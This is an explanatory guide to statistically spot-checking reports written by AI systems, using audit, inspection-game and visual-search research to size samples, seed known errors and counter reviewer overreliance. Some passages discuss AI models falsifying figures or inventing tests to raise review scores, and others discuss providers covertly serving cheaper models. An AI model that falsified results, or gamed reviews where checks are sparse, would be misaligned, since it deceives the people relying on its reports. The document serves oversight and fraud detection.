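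Suppose a report's total savings of $100 million come from 50 regions with $2 million each, and someone wants to inflate the total by $10 million. If no region's figure can be more than 20% too high without looking odd, they have to alter 25 figures, and 300 random checks have a 53% chance of finding at least one. If they can double a region's savings without anyone noticing, they need to alter only five figures, and the chance falls to 14%. Recalculating the total won't reveal this, because it will match the altered figures. It is safer to plan for five altered figures, and to check odd-looking figures in addition to the random sample.

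#### Who makes the list?

Election auditors work from a ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots each batch contains. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, explain that auditors can't simply take these numbers from the voting machines they are auditing. If the batch sizes are wrong by about as much as the winning margin, the audit's guarantee can fail. But they estimate that counting every ballot by hand can take 95% to 99% of total audit time in large states. They propose getting a rough count by weighing the ballots or measuring the stacks, comparing it with the machines' count, and then counting a random selection of batches exactly.

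For the same reason, the AI system that wrote the report shouldn't supply the list of figures. If it left out the 20 altered ones, the list would still have 9,980 entries and look complete, but no sample from it could include a false figure. Listing the figures on a few random pages by hand, as described earlier, is a weak defense. If those pages hold 500 of the 10,000 figures, the reviewers have only about a 64% chance of seeing any of the 20. A separate program can search every page for numbers that are missing from the list.

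### How many checks it takes to find an altered figure

Nuclear inspectors have a standard formula for this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries still have the nuclear material they declared. Its inspectors begin with the amount that matters, which for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb. If each container holds 0.4 kilograms, a country would have to empty 20 containers to get that much. The number of containers to check is

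n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of containers, d is the number that the country would have to empty, and β (beta) is the risk the inspectors accept of missing all the emptied containers. The formula comes from setting the approximation (1 − n/N)^d from "How many figures to check" equal to β and solving for n.

If 20 of 10,000 figures have been altered and a reviewer wants a 95% chance of finding at least one, β is 0.05. Then 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861, and n is 10,000 × (1 − 0.861), or about 1,390 checks. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 230 hours.

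If the reviewers check 300 figures and recognize every altered one they check, they have a 46% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If they recognize half of the altered figures they check, the chance drops to 26%. With perfect recognition, the chance would reach 95% only if about 98 figures had been altered.

The reviewers can improve their chances of finding falsified figures by focusing on those that someone had a motive to change. For each conclusion, they can ask who would gain if it were stronger, and which figures that person would have to change. If the 20 altered figures are all among 2,150 candidates, randomly checking 300 of those candidates gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a guess about motives can be wrong, so the reviewers should keep drawing part of the sample uniformly from the whole report.

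Good provenance records can also make each check faster. In the earlier example, they allowed 1,000 checks in the same 50 hours, which would raise the chance of finding at least one of 20 altered figures anywhere in the report from 46% to 88%.

### When does cheating pay?

A 46% chance of discovery might deter an author who has much to lose. Game theorists study this in inspection games, in which one player decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to check.

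Suppose cheating brings a gain G if nobody notices and a loss L if somebody does, while honesty brings neither. If p is the probability of detection, the cheat can expect

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive as long as p is below G/(G + L), so cheating pays until the detection probability reaches that value.

Say the consulting firm's bonus is $50,000 and discovery would cost it future contracts worth $450,000. The threshold is 50,000/500,000, or 10%. If the firm can get the bonus by altering one figure and the reviewers check 3% of all figures, cheating earns it $35,000 on average. With 3% of figures checked, cheating would be unprofitable only if the loss were more than 32 times the gain.

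If the firm has to alter eight figures to keep the report consistent, the chance that the reviewers check at least one is 1 − 0.97^8, or 22%, and cheating costs the firm about $58,000 on average. Consistency tests on all 10,000 figures therefore help even against a careful cheat who passes them, because the cheat has to falsify more figures to do so. The simplest solution for the figure that triggers the bonus, though, is to check it every time.

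This calculation treats the detection probability as fixed, but it depends on reviewers' incentives. If a check costs $5 and a false figure that gets through costs $500, a check is worthwhile only if the figure has more than a 1% chance of being false. Reviewers who decide case by case will check less when cheating is rare, which makes cheating attractive again. In the standard game-theory model, the cheating rate settles at about 1%, and a higher penalty for cheating doesn't lower it because reviewers respond by checking less. Reviewers can avoid this by committing to a checking rate in advance. They should announce the rate, because checks can't deter an author who doesn't know about them, but keep the selection of figures unpredictable.

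### Do audits deter people?

The economist Benjamin Olken tested this in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money, and published the results in 2007. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned before construction started that auditors would certainly check their project. Engineers later dug into the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labor should have cost, and compared the estimate with the villages' accounts.

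About 28% of the reported spending was missing in the villages with the usual 4% risk of an audit, compared with about 19% in the villages that expected one. The audits therefore prevented almost a third of the losses. Most of the losses remained even when an audit was certain, perhaps because an auditor's visit doesn't guarantee proof or punishment. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to relatives, which may have replaced some of the money they no longer took.

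Olken's experiment raised the risk of an audit from 4% to 100%, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a 3% check. Brazil has selected municipalities for anti-corruption audits by public lottery, which is closer to a spot check. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan estimated in 2018 that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8%. They attribute this mainly to fear of legal consequences. Both studies suggest that audits deter some people and that the size of the effect depends on what happens after an audit finds a problem.

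### Does the argument apply to AI models?

The inspection game assumes that the player being inspected loses something when caught cheating. A consulting firm can lose clients, but an AI model that has finished a report may lose nothing when reviewers reject it. If this loss, L, is zero, the threshold G/(G + L) is 1, and cheating stays profitable at any detection probability below 100%.

Training can supply the penalty, because it makes behavior more common when that behavior earns more reward than the alternatives. Suppose a model in training gets an extra reward G when a false figure gets through and a penalty L when a check catches it. On average, falsification then earns more than honesty until the detection probability reaches G/(G + L), the same threshold as before. This holds even if the model doesn't fear the penalty or know about the checks. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*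 shows the danger of having no checks. Invented tests raised the review score, so a model trained to maximize that score would probably learn to invent more of them.

This penalty only works for whoever trains the model. A government department that buys one report can't change how the model behaves next time unless its findings reach the developer. The penalty also applies only to falsifications that the checks catch, so a model may learn to falsify in ways they miss. Reviewers would then find fewer false figures, but the report would be no more accurate.

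Another reply is that customers can stop using a model that falsifies results. Even if this doesn't deter the model, the company behind it loses sales and so has a reason to train the model differently. The inspection game then applies to the company. This works only if customers can detect falsification and tell others about it.

There is little evidence on whether announcing checks changes what current models do. Li, Fung and colleagues varied how strongly the instructions demanded the target, and the models didn't respond consistently. Grok 4.20's rate of intentional violations rose from 56% to 69% when the instructions required the target instead of just mentioning it, while GPT-5.5's fell from 25% to 18%. But the study didn't vary the chance of getting caught. Until someone tests that, it seems wise to choose a sample large enough to find falsified figures without relying on deterrence.

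### Random audits of AI providers

Companies that sell access to AI models have a financial motive to cheat, and they can do it in ways that customers can't see. They could run a cheaper model than the one advertised, use less precise arithmetic, or charge for more text than the model generated. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose random audits to catch them.

The provider publishes a hash of the model it claims to use. With each answer, it sends the customer a code that locks in the model's internal calculations, so the provider can't change them afterwards. An auditor sends questions while posing as an ordinary customer and reveals who they are only after receiving an answer. The auditor then demands a cryptographic proof of how far the calculations differ from those of the advertised model. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers slightly differently,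 but a cheaper model produces much larger differences.

In their example, the provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the test recognizes only 1% of the dishonest answers it examines. Each audited request therefore has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider. For a 95% chance of at least one detection, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

This number is the same whether the provider answers a million requests a day or a billion. A proof takes 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the answer, but 3,000 proofs require a negligible share of a large provider's computing power. Keeping the necessary records slowed the tested systems by at most 1%.

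The example assumes that the test never flags an honest provider. To guard against false alarms, Guo and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, under which the auditor checks 3,000 requests a day and rejects the provider only after four alarms. An honest provider would fail on fewer than one day in ten million. A provider that cheats on 10% of requests would fail on at least 30% of days, so it would have about a 0.002% chance of getting through a month. In their experiments, the test detected 1.3% to 10% of answers produced with less precise arithmetic and at least 42% of those from a smaller model.

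Such a weak test is good enough only because the provider has to cheat often to save much money. If only 20 of a report's 10,000 figures (0.2%) are false, reviewers who recognize 1% of the false figures they check would need about 150,000 checks. The method's secrecy does carry over to checking reports. If the provider could recognize the auditor's questions, it could answer those honestly and cheat on all the others. Likewise, an organization that checks only some of the weekly reports it gets from an AI system should wait until each report arrives to decide whether to check it, and give the system no sign beforehand.

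## Keeping reviewers able to notice errors

Most of the upper bounds so far assume that reviewers recognize every wrong figure they check. But reviewers get tired, trust a text because it is fluent, or find a matching number in the source without noticing that it belongs to another year. Reviewer sensitivity is the probability that a reviewer who checks a wrong figure recognizes the error. If reviewers measure this probability, they can correct their statistics for the errors they miss.

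### How missed errors change the result

Suppose a share p of the figures is wrong and reviewers recognize a share s of the wrong figures they check. Each random check then finds an error with probability p × s instead of p. If n checks find no errors, the rule of three becomes

upper bound ≈ 3/(n × s)

With a sensitivity of 60%, 300 clean checks are worth only 180 perfect ones. The upper bound is about 1.7% instead of 1%.

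| Reviewer sensitivity | Upper bound after 300 clean checks | Checks needed for the 2% limit, no errors found | Checks needed for the 2% limit, one error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 148 | 234 |
| 80% | 1.2% | about 185 | about 293 |
| 60% | 1.7% | about 247 | about 390 |
| 40% | 2.5% | about 370 | about 585 |

The rule of accepting a report with at most one error in 300 checks is therefore too lenient for reviewers who miss 40% of errors. A report with 200 wrong figures would pass about 12% of the time, compared with less than 2% if they missed none. Missed errors also make estimates too low. If reviewers find three errors in 300 checks, the sample probably contains five, which suggests about 167 wrong figures in the whole report.

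Slower checks don't always help, because the bound depends on the number of checks times their sensitivity. In 50 hours, reviewers can do 300 ten-minute checks or 200 fifteen-minute checks. The slower checks give a tighter bound only if they raise sensitivity from 60% to more than 90%. But an average of 60% may hide a kind of error that reviewers almost never notice, such as a correct number with the wrong definition. Slowing down makes sense in that case, because adding more quick checks will still miss nearly all of those errors.

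### Measuring sensitivity with seeded errors

A missed error looks the same in the results as a correct figure, so ordinary checks can't show what share of errors a reviewer catches. Somebody can measure this by seeding the figures with known errors, counting how many the reviewer finds, and removing them all afterwards.

If reviewers find 18 of 30 seeded errors, their estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 77%. After 300 clean checks, the upper bound on the report's error rate is 1.3% if sensitivity is 77% and 2.4% if it is 41%, so even a clean sample might not show that the report meets the 2% limit. Using 41% is the cautious choice. There is a 2.5% chance that the true sensitivity is below 41% and a 5% chance that the checks find unusually few errors by luck, so the 2.4% bound is too low at most 7.5% of the time.

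More seeded errors narrow the interval. A team that finds 180 of 300 seeded errors over ten reports can estimate its sensitivity at between 54% and 66%, if the reviewers and the type of report stay about the same.

#### Keeping the seeds out of the report

The safest method is never to put the seeds into the report at all:

1. The reviewers freeze the report and record its hash, as described in the previous section.
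2. A coordinator who won't check any figures in this round picks 30 figures outside the sample and confirms that they are correct, since a figure that is already wrong can't serve as a seed.
3. The coordinator copies the 300 sampled figures and the 30 extra ones into a separate review sheet, with the text around them, and changes the 30 in that sheet only. A program then shuffles the list.
4. The coordinator keeps a sealed list of the seeds and their original values. The reviewers work from the sheet and don't open the report, where they could see the originals.
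5. Afterwards, the coordinator removes the seeds from the results before anyone counts errors or makes corrections, and confirms that the report's hash hasn't changed.

If the reviewers later issue a corrected version, a program should compare the 30 figures with the sealed list once more.

#### Are seeded errors realistic?

It is hard to make a deliberate error that resembles an accidental one. Aurigemma and Panko (2010) point out in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* that people who seed errors tend to choose simple ones. Software engineers have used seeded errors since the 1970s to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. According to Aurigemma and Panko, these estimates have worked for bugs that are easy to find but not for difficult ones.

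The evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether errors are seeded or natural. When Aurigemma and Panko had people inspect spreadsheets with natural errors, the detection rates were similar to those in studies with seeded ones. Two software inspection tools flagged 80% and 84% of the seeded errors in an earlier study, but the two tools that Aurigemma and Panko tried on natural errors were almost useless. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that AI systems that review scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions written by a language model. Human raters thought that 34% of a sample of those contradictions didn't fit the sentences around them, which may have made them easier to detect.

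Seeds should also cover the kinds of error in the earlier table, in roughly the proportions that reviewers have found, because some kinds are easier to catch than others. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, planted wrong figures in short briefs about company results and had an AI model look for them. The model caught 89% of the figures taken from another company in the same brief, which left a visible duplicate, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds, such as transposed digits or a figure from an earlier period. The best seeds are probably mistakes that the same AI system made in earlier reports.

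Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly mark 1% of correct figures as errors, 300 checks of a perfect report produce about three false alarms, enough to fail it. Someone should confirm each reported error against the source before counting it.

### Do people miss rare errors more often?

If 1% of a report's figures are wrong, reviewers see 99 correct figures for every wrong one. Psychologists have found that people miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In a typical experiment, participants look at hundreds of pictures and say whether each contains a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Making the target rarer can raise the share of missed targets from 10% to 30% or 40%.

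*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches where 1% to 30% of the pictures had a target and searches where 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before they said a target was there, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't change measurably. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ clearly from novices.

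The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which often happens when studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

The shift was larger in experiments where participants learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was no target, so people come to expect none. Feedback after a block of pictures had no clear effect, but all the evidence on this comes from a single publication.

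#### Adding targets on purpose

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a remedy much like seeded errors. Students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of 250 pictures. In one condition, the researchers added 50 pictures with known answers and told the students the answer after each. With these probes, students found the T more often in the ordinary pictures, whether the probes came in one block or were scattered throughout, and false alarms stayed rare.

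In later experiments, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the probes contained one letter, detection of the other didn't improve. An eye-tracking experiment suggests why. When 80% of the probes contained the same letter, overall detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, but the students didn't inspect more objects. They looked sooner at objects that resembled the letter most common in the probes.

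Planting only transposed digits as test errors is risky, because reviewers might get better at noticing those but no better at noticing wrong definitions.

Probes also helped without feedback, apparently because they made targets seem more common. With feedback, they also helped with the rarely probed letter. The feedback result doesn't contradict the meta-analysis, because feedback in this experiment followed only pictures that contained a target. A sensible rule for spot checks, though apparently untested on figures, would be to show reviewers the seeds they missed but not congratulate them after every correct figure.

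Seeds may therefore change the sensitivity they are supposed to measure. Thirty seeds among 330 figures raise the share of wrong figures from 1% to 10%, which may keep reviewers more alert. The measured sensitivity then applies only to checks that include seeds, so reviewers should use seeds in every round instead of relying for years on a single measurement. Airports similarly project false images of weapons into scans of real bags. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners at airports with this system detected more threats, though the detailed performance data are classified.

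#### Inserted cases or a second reader?

Reviewing seeded errors takes time that could go to a second review. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared these two uses of time with the same workload. In one arrangement, two people examined every simulated breast scan and a third settled disagreements, as radiologists do in the Australian state of Victoria. In the other, one person examined each scan and used the time saved to examine extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%.

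In the more realistic of the two experiments, the extra images helped people find more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. People were no better at telling tumors from harmless spots, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The participants were mostly students, and only seven pairs did the initial screening. A false alarm also does less harm in a spot check, where a second look at the source usually shows whether the figure is right, than in cancer screening, where it can lead to a biopsy.

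#### Wandering minds

Boredom may explain part of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 pictures each, with targets in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the pictures, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds wandered, and once the statistical models included mind wandering, the rarity of the targets explained little more.

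Dewis and colleagues don't conclude that mind wandering explains everything, because the best models were only slightly better than the others. One result also fits poorly with boredom. Rare targets were associated with more mind wandering only on pictures that contained a target, although participants couldn't know in advance which ones did. Still, if attention is a large part of the problem, breaks and varied work should help.

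People also differ greatly in how well they find rare targets. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, describe an earlier experiment in which 3 of 40 people found none of the rare targets and 8 found all of them. In their own test of 141 students, those who did well when targets were common also tended to do well when they were rare, and the best searchers took longer to decide that no target was there. A team's sensitivity of 60% could come from one reviewer who finds 13 of 15 seeds and another who finds 5 of 15, so recording each person's results separately is worthwhile.

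All these experiments used visual search tasks, in which people scan a picture for a shape, usually for a few seconds. A reviewer checking a figure has a source, a definite value to compare and several minutes. The experiments make it plausible that reviewers become less suspicious when errors are rare, but we can't use them to estimate how many wrong figures reviewers miss.

### How many errors people find in spreadsheets

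In spreadsheet experiments, people enter 95% to 98% of cells correctly but find only about 50% to 80% of errors when they inspect cells, according to Aurigemma and Panko. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives similar rates for other work. Software inspectors who work alone find 40% to 60% of errors, and fewer if they rush or go on too long. Proofreaders find 85% to 95% of typos that produce a non-word, such as "ther", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word. Wrong figures resemble real-word typos, because $37.9 billion is as plausible a sales figure as $39.7 billion.

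In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), Bishop and McDaid gave 13 professionals and 34 students a spreadsheet with 42 seeded errors. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%. A program recorded which cells each person selected and for how long. The share of cells that people inspected explained about 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected, so people probably missed many errors because they didn't inspect the cells containing them.

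Experience didn't always help. One formula tested whether spending exceeded a limit of 7,000, but a note on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals fixed it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula so easily that they didn't read it closely.

Reviewers also notice some kinds of error more often than others. Aurigemma and Panko report a study in which 65 experienced users found, on average, 37% of 15 seeded errors. The users found 58% of the formulas that left out a variable, 32% of the typing errors in the data and 15% of the numbers stored as text.

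A sensitivity of 60% is therefore a reasonable assumption for reviewers who haven't measured their own. It may be too high, because participants in these studies knew they were looking for errors, and Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet had far more errors than a report with a 1% error rate would. It may also be too low, because most participants, unlike reviewers of a report with traceable sources, had no source documents that gave the right value for each cell.

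### What changes when an AI wrote the text

A reviewer of an AI-written report sees the AI's answer before forming their own. This may lead to overreliance, where people accept wrong answers they would have rejected without the AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to check court cases against legal requirements. They accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they generally did better than the assistant alone or people working without it.

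*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports less encouraging results on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence, which is where help matters most. The model got 76 of them wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers helped them considerably when the model was right and made no clear difference when it was wrong. People who saw a wrong AI answer adopted it more often than not. When people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answer, they showed fewer signs of overreliance but also gained much less on questions the model got right.

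Showing people the AI's evidence but not its verdict helps them check facts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI assistance for this task. Seeing the verdict produced no overall gain, because it helped when the verdict was right and hurt when it was wrong. Seeing only the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on questions the AI judged correctly, and did no harm on questions it judged incorrectly (64.0% compared with 61.5% without help).

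Prompting people to reflect is less promising. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared such prompts in AI-assisted writing. People who considered the assumptions behind the AI's plan missed fewer errors than people who considered "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt.

#### A more accurate AI gets less scrutiny

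As AI systems improve, people see fewer errors and have less reason to check. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked with an AI that drew diagrams and made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the AI less. The experiment didn't measure checking, but a reviewer who has seen 200 correct figures in a row may well trust the next one too much.

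Lijo directly tested the effect on checking, but with an AI reviewer (Claude Sonnet 5.5) instead of people. Each brief contained nine figures, and 30% of the briefs had one planted error. The reviewer could look up any figure in the companies' filings. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes of lost time and each missed error as ten hours.

| What the reviewer knew about the error rate | Reviews without a single lookup | Briefs that went out with a wrong figure |
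|---|---|---|
| The true rate, 30% | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| A false rate, 3% | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |

The misinformed reviewer was just as able to recognize errors. Across all versions of the experiment, it corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error. The 16 errors it missed were all in briefs where it never looked up such a line. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

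Lijo stresses that this is not direct evidence about people, but also discusses an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave consultants a task that GPT-4 would do badly. Without AI, 84.5% answered correctly, and the average time was 38 minutes. With GPT-4, 70.6% answered correctly, and the average time was 31 minutes. With GPT-4 and a guide to using it, those figures fell to 60.0% and 26 minutes. The consultants who used GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have had little reason to check its answers because mistakes in the experiment had no consequences for them.

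Both cases suggest that managers shouldn't tell reviewers that a system is "99% accurate" unless the number comes from similar reports. They should also decide how thorough each check has to be, instead of leaving it to each reviewer's impression of the AI.

### Why paying for accuracy stops working

Even a reviewer who knows the true error rate may have little reason to look. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyze how to pay people who correct an AI's work when the employer can't see how hard they try. If the AI is wrong with probability p and a reviewer catches a share s of its errors, the final answer is correct with probability

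1 − p × (1 − s)

When p is small, this is close to 1 even if the reviewer does nothing.

Suppose a ten-minute check costs a reviewer $5 in effort and catches 60% of errors, and the employer pays a fixed amount for every figure that is right. If 1% of the AI's figures are wrong, checking raises the chance of payment by 0.6 percentage points, so the payment would have to be at least $833 per figure ($5/0.006) to make checking worthwhile. If the AI improves and only 0.1% of its figures are wrong, the payment has to rise to $8,333.

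Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse. They prove that when pay is proportional to accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More complex schemes, such as a bonus for high overall accuracy or for agreeing with other reviewers, can slow this growth but not stop it. Auditing a random few of a reviewer's verdicts doesn't solve the problem either, because nearly all of those figures will be right too.

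One proposed solution is to pay reviewers a bonus for each seeded error they correct. If a share ρ of the figures are seeds and the bonus is b, each check earns the reviewer ρ × s × b on average, where s is the chance of catching a seeded error when checking it. This amount doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. With 30 seeds among 330 figures and s = 0.6, the bonus has to be about $92 to cover $5 of effort per check. Reviewers who find 18 seeds then earn about $1,650, equivalent to $30 an hour for 55 hours.

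The scheme fails if reviewers can always recognize a seed without doing the check, because they will check the seeds and approve everything else. If they can sometimes tell, it still works, but they put less effort into figures that don't look like seeds. The model also assumes that reviewers know the share of seeds and respond rationally to money, and that the employer knows how reviewers' effort affects detection. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only with simulated reviewers. It still beat the alternatives when these reviewers responded less to money than expected, but nobody yet knows how real reviewers would behave.

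A reviewer should have to give the right value and its source to earn the bonus. If flagging a figure were enough, a reviewer could earn it by flagging all 330.

The problem remains even when reviewers get a fixed salary. A manager who sees 300 approved figures and no reported errors can't tell whether the reviewer checked them carefully or approved them all in five minutes, unless the figures included seeds (errors planted on purpose).

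### Working rules

The best-supported limit on session length comes from software inspection. In Michael Fagan's 1976 method, inspectors cover about 100 statements of code in a session and stop after about two hours, because longer inspections find a smaller share of the errors. Two hours is enough for 12 ten-minute checks, or 40 if good records cut each check to three minutes. At two sessions a day, one reviewer would need about two and a half weeks for 300 ten-minute checks. Aurigemma and Panko note that nobody has formally tested such limits for spreadsheets, and the same seems true of reports. Reviewers can test them by comparing how many seeded errors they find early and late in a session.

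Reviewers should work out each value before they see the AI's number. The review sheet can show "Net sales rose by ___ in the quarter" for the reviewer to fill in. A program then compares the reviewer's entry with the number in the report. This exact procedure is untested, but the fact-checking results support hiding the AI's verdict while showing its evidence.

Hiding the number also shows whether the reviewer opened the source for each figure, since a reviewer who hasn't can't enter a matching value. It works less well when the AI used the wrong row of the right table, because a reviewer who follows the AI's record to that row will copy the same number. The reviewer should therefore write down which measure, period and group the sentence requires before opening the record. Many of the planted errors should be wrong-row errors.

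A second reviewer raises sensitivity, but by less than if reviewers missed errors independently. Bishop and McDaid combined the results of every possible group of three students and found that a group would have corrected 81% of the errors on average, compared with about 93% under independence. An earlier experiment with real groups of three found 83%, and the whole gain came from combining the errors that members had found on their own. Reviewers should therefore check separately, then combine their lists. This is the best-tested of these rules, though only on spreadsheets.

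Assigning a second reviewer to every figure is a poor use of limited time if the aim is a low upper bound on the error rate. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch at most 84%, but they could check only 150 figures in the time that single reviewers need for 300. That is equivalent to 126 perfect checks instead of 180, and it raises the upper bound after a clean sample from 1.7% to 2.4%. Second reviewers are more useful for the 40 figures that support the report's conclusions. A single reviewer would miss an error in one of these figures 40% of the time, while two would both miss it 16% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and somewhat more often if they weren't.

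## What to do when a check finds an error, or finds none

Suppose the reviewers have checked 300 of the report's 10,000 figures and found three wrong. They should correct those three, but that hardly changes the report's error rate. The sample contains 3% of the figures, so on average it contains 3% of the errors. If 100 of the 10,000 figures are wrong, correcting three leaves 97, and the error rate falls from 1% to 0.97%.

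### From the sample to a decision

After correcting the errors, the reviewers project them onto the whole report. They divide the number of errors by the share of figures they checked, just as the PCAOB's auditor turned $3,000 of overstatements in 50 of 1,000 items into $60,000. Three errors in 3% of the figures suggest 100 in the report. They add any errors from figures they checked in full, then calculate the upper bound and compare it with the limit, here 200 wrong figures:

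| Errors in 300 checks | Projected wrong figures | Upper bound | Below the limit of 200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97 | Yes |
| 1 | 33 | 155 | Yes |
| 2 | 67 | 206 | No |
| 3 | 100 | 254 | No |

The PCAOB lets auditors judge the uncertainty without calculating it. In its example, an auditor can tolerate a $50,000 error in a $1 million account. If the projected error is $10,000, the risk that the true error exceeds $50,000 is acceptably low, but if the projected error is close to $50,000, that risk is too high.

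A report with two errors in the sample fails, even though the best estimate is only a third of the limit. With six errors, the best estimate itself reaches the limit of 200, and the author should correct the report before anyone does more sampling.

The projection estimates how many figures are wrong but not which ones, so reviewers can't use it to correct the report. Before accepting a clean sample, they should check how many seeded errors they caught.

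### Looking for the cause

The Australian standard *ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (AUASB, 2009) requires auditors to investigate the cause of every error. If several errors share a feature, such as a location or period, the auditor may test every item with that feature. The standard follows the international one and applied until 2021.

Suppose two of the three wrong figures came from the same script. This could be a coincidence. If 50 scripts each produced the same number of figures, at least two of three random figures would share a script about 6% of the time. The reviewers read the script and find that it takes values from the wrong year's column. They fix the script, rerun it, and use a program to compare all 200 of its figures with those in the report. If 70 differ, they correct all 70 in the report.

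If the cause of an error could have affected other figures, reviewers should check every figure that came from the same source or script. Such causes include misread columns, wrong units in a source table and faulty prompts. Reviewers can identify these figures from the provenance records.

After repairing the script's figures, the reviewers should draw a new sample from the repaired report rather than drop those figures from the old one. Although the other 294 sampled figures contain only one error, which would be good enough to pass, the reviewers would be choosing what to leave out after seeing where the errors were, and almost any error belongs to some group they could leave out.

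AUASB accepts that an error was a one-off only in "extremely rare" cases, when further work has made the auditor highly certain that the error doesn't represent others. The same caution makes sense when a report's author argues that an error was a one-off, because if only one figure in the report had this kind of error, 300 random checks would have had a 3% chance of including it.

Reviewers can sometimes prove that an error is isolated. For example, they might find in the editing log that someone typed one figure by hand, then use a program to confirm that the other 9,999 match the scripts' output. They can then leave the error out of the projection, but they still count it as one wrong figure.

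### When an error looks deliberate

Some errors suggest falsification, such as a saved extract that differs from the original source, or a set of errors that all favor the same conclusion. If honest errors are equally likely to help or hurt the conclusion, five errors will all help it only about 3% of the time.

A larger sample is not enough in this case. Doubling the sample to 600 figures would raise the chance of finding at least one of 20 altered figures from 46% to 71%, so the reviewers could still miss them all. They may also have marked altered figures as correct because the author had also altered the records they checked against.

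The reviewers should therefore:

- save copies of the report, the records and the logs before the author can change them;
- repeat earlier checks that relied on the author's material, using sources they obtain themselves;
- check every figure that the same person or system had a reason to change;
- look at other reports from the same author.

Reviewers should also ask the author for an explanation, but not rely on it alone. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, auditors should find support for management's explanations of significant unusual items, and change or add procedures when they discover a new risk. The IAASB (2025), which sets international auditing standards, has added to its fraud standard a section on responding to identified or suspected fraud. The revised standard applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

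### Why reviewers can't keep checking until a report passes

Reviewers who find two errors in 300 checks can't then pass the report by checking ten more figures. Suppose they accept a report if the first 148 checks are clean. If not, they continue to 234 and accept it with one error, or to 310 and accept it with two. Each rule on its own would pass a report with 200 wrong figures at most 5% of the time. Together they pass it about 9% of the time, because the report has three chances to pass.

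Each additional look at the results further raises the risk of a false alarm. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) reports simulated tests of whether a coin is fair, with a nominal 5% risk of wrongly calling a fair coin biased. Testing after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, and stopping at any significant result, raised that risk to 16.5%.

People often decide whether to collect more data after seeing whether their results are significant, without meaning to cheat. In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, cited in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), 56% admitted doing this. One researcher, who later disavowed her famous study of "power posing", recalled testing about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, and looking at the results along the way because it seemed like a way to save money.

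Reviewers can look early if they plan for it. AICPA's guide has a four-step plan for an error limit of 5% and a 10% risk of wrong acceptance:

| Total checked | Accept with | Continue with | Fail with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 errors | 1–3 | 4 |
| 101 | up to 1 | 2–3 | 4 |
| 152 | up to 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 203 | up to 3 | – | 4 |

If 0.5% of the items are wrong, the auditor checks 65 on average, compared with 77 under a fixed plan, but may have to check 203.

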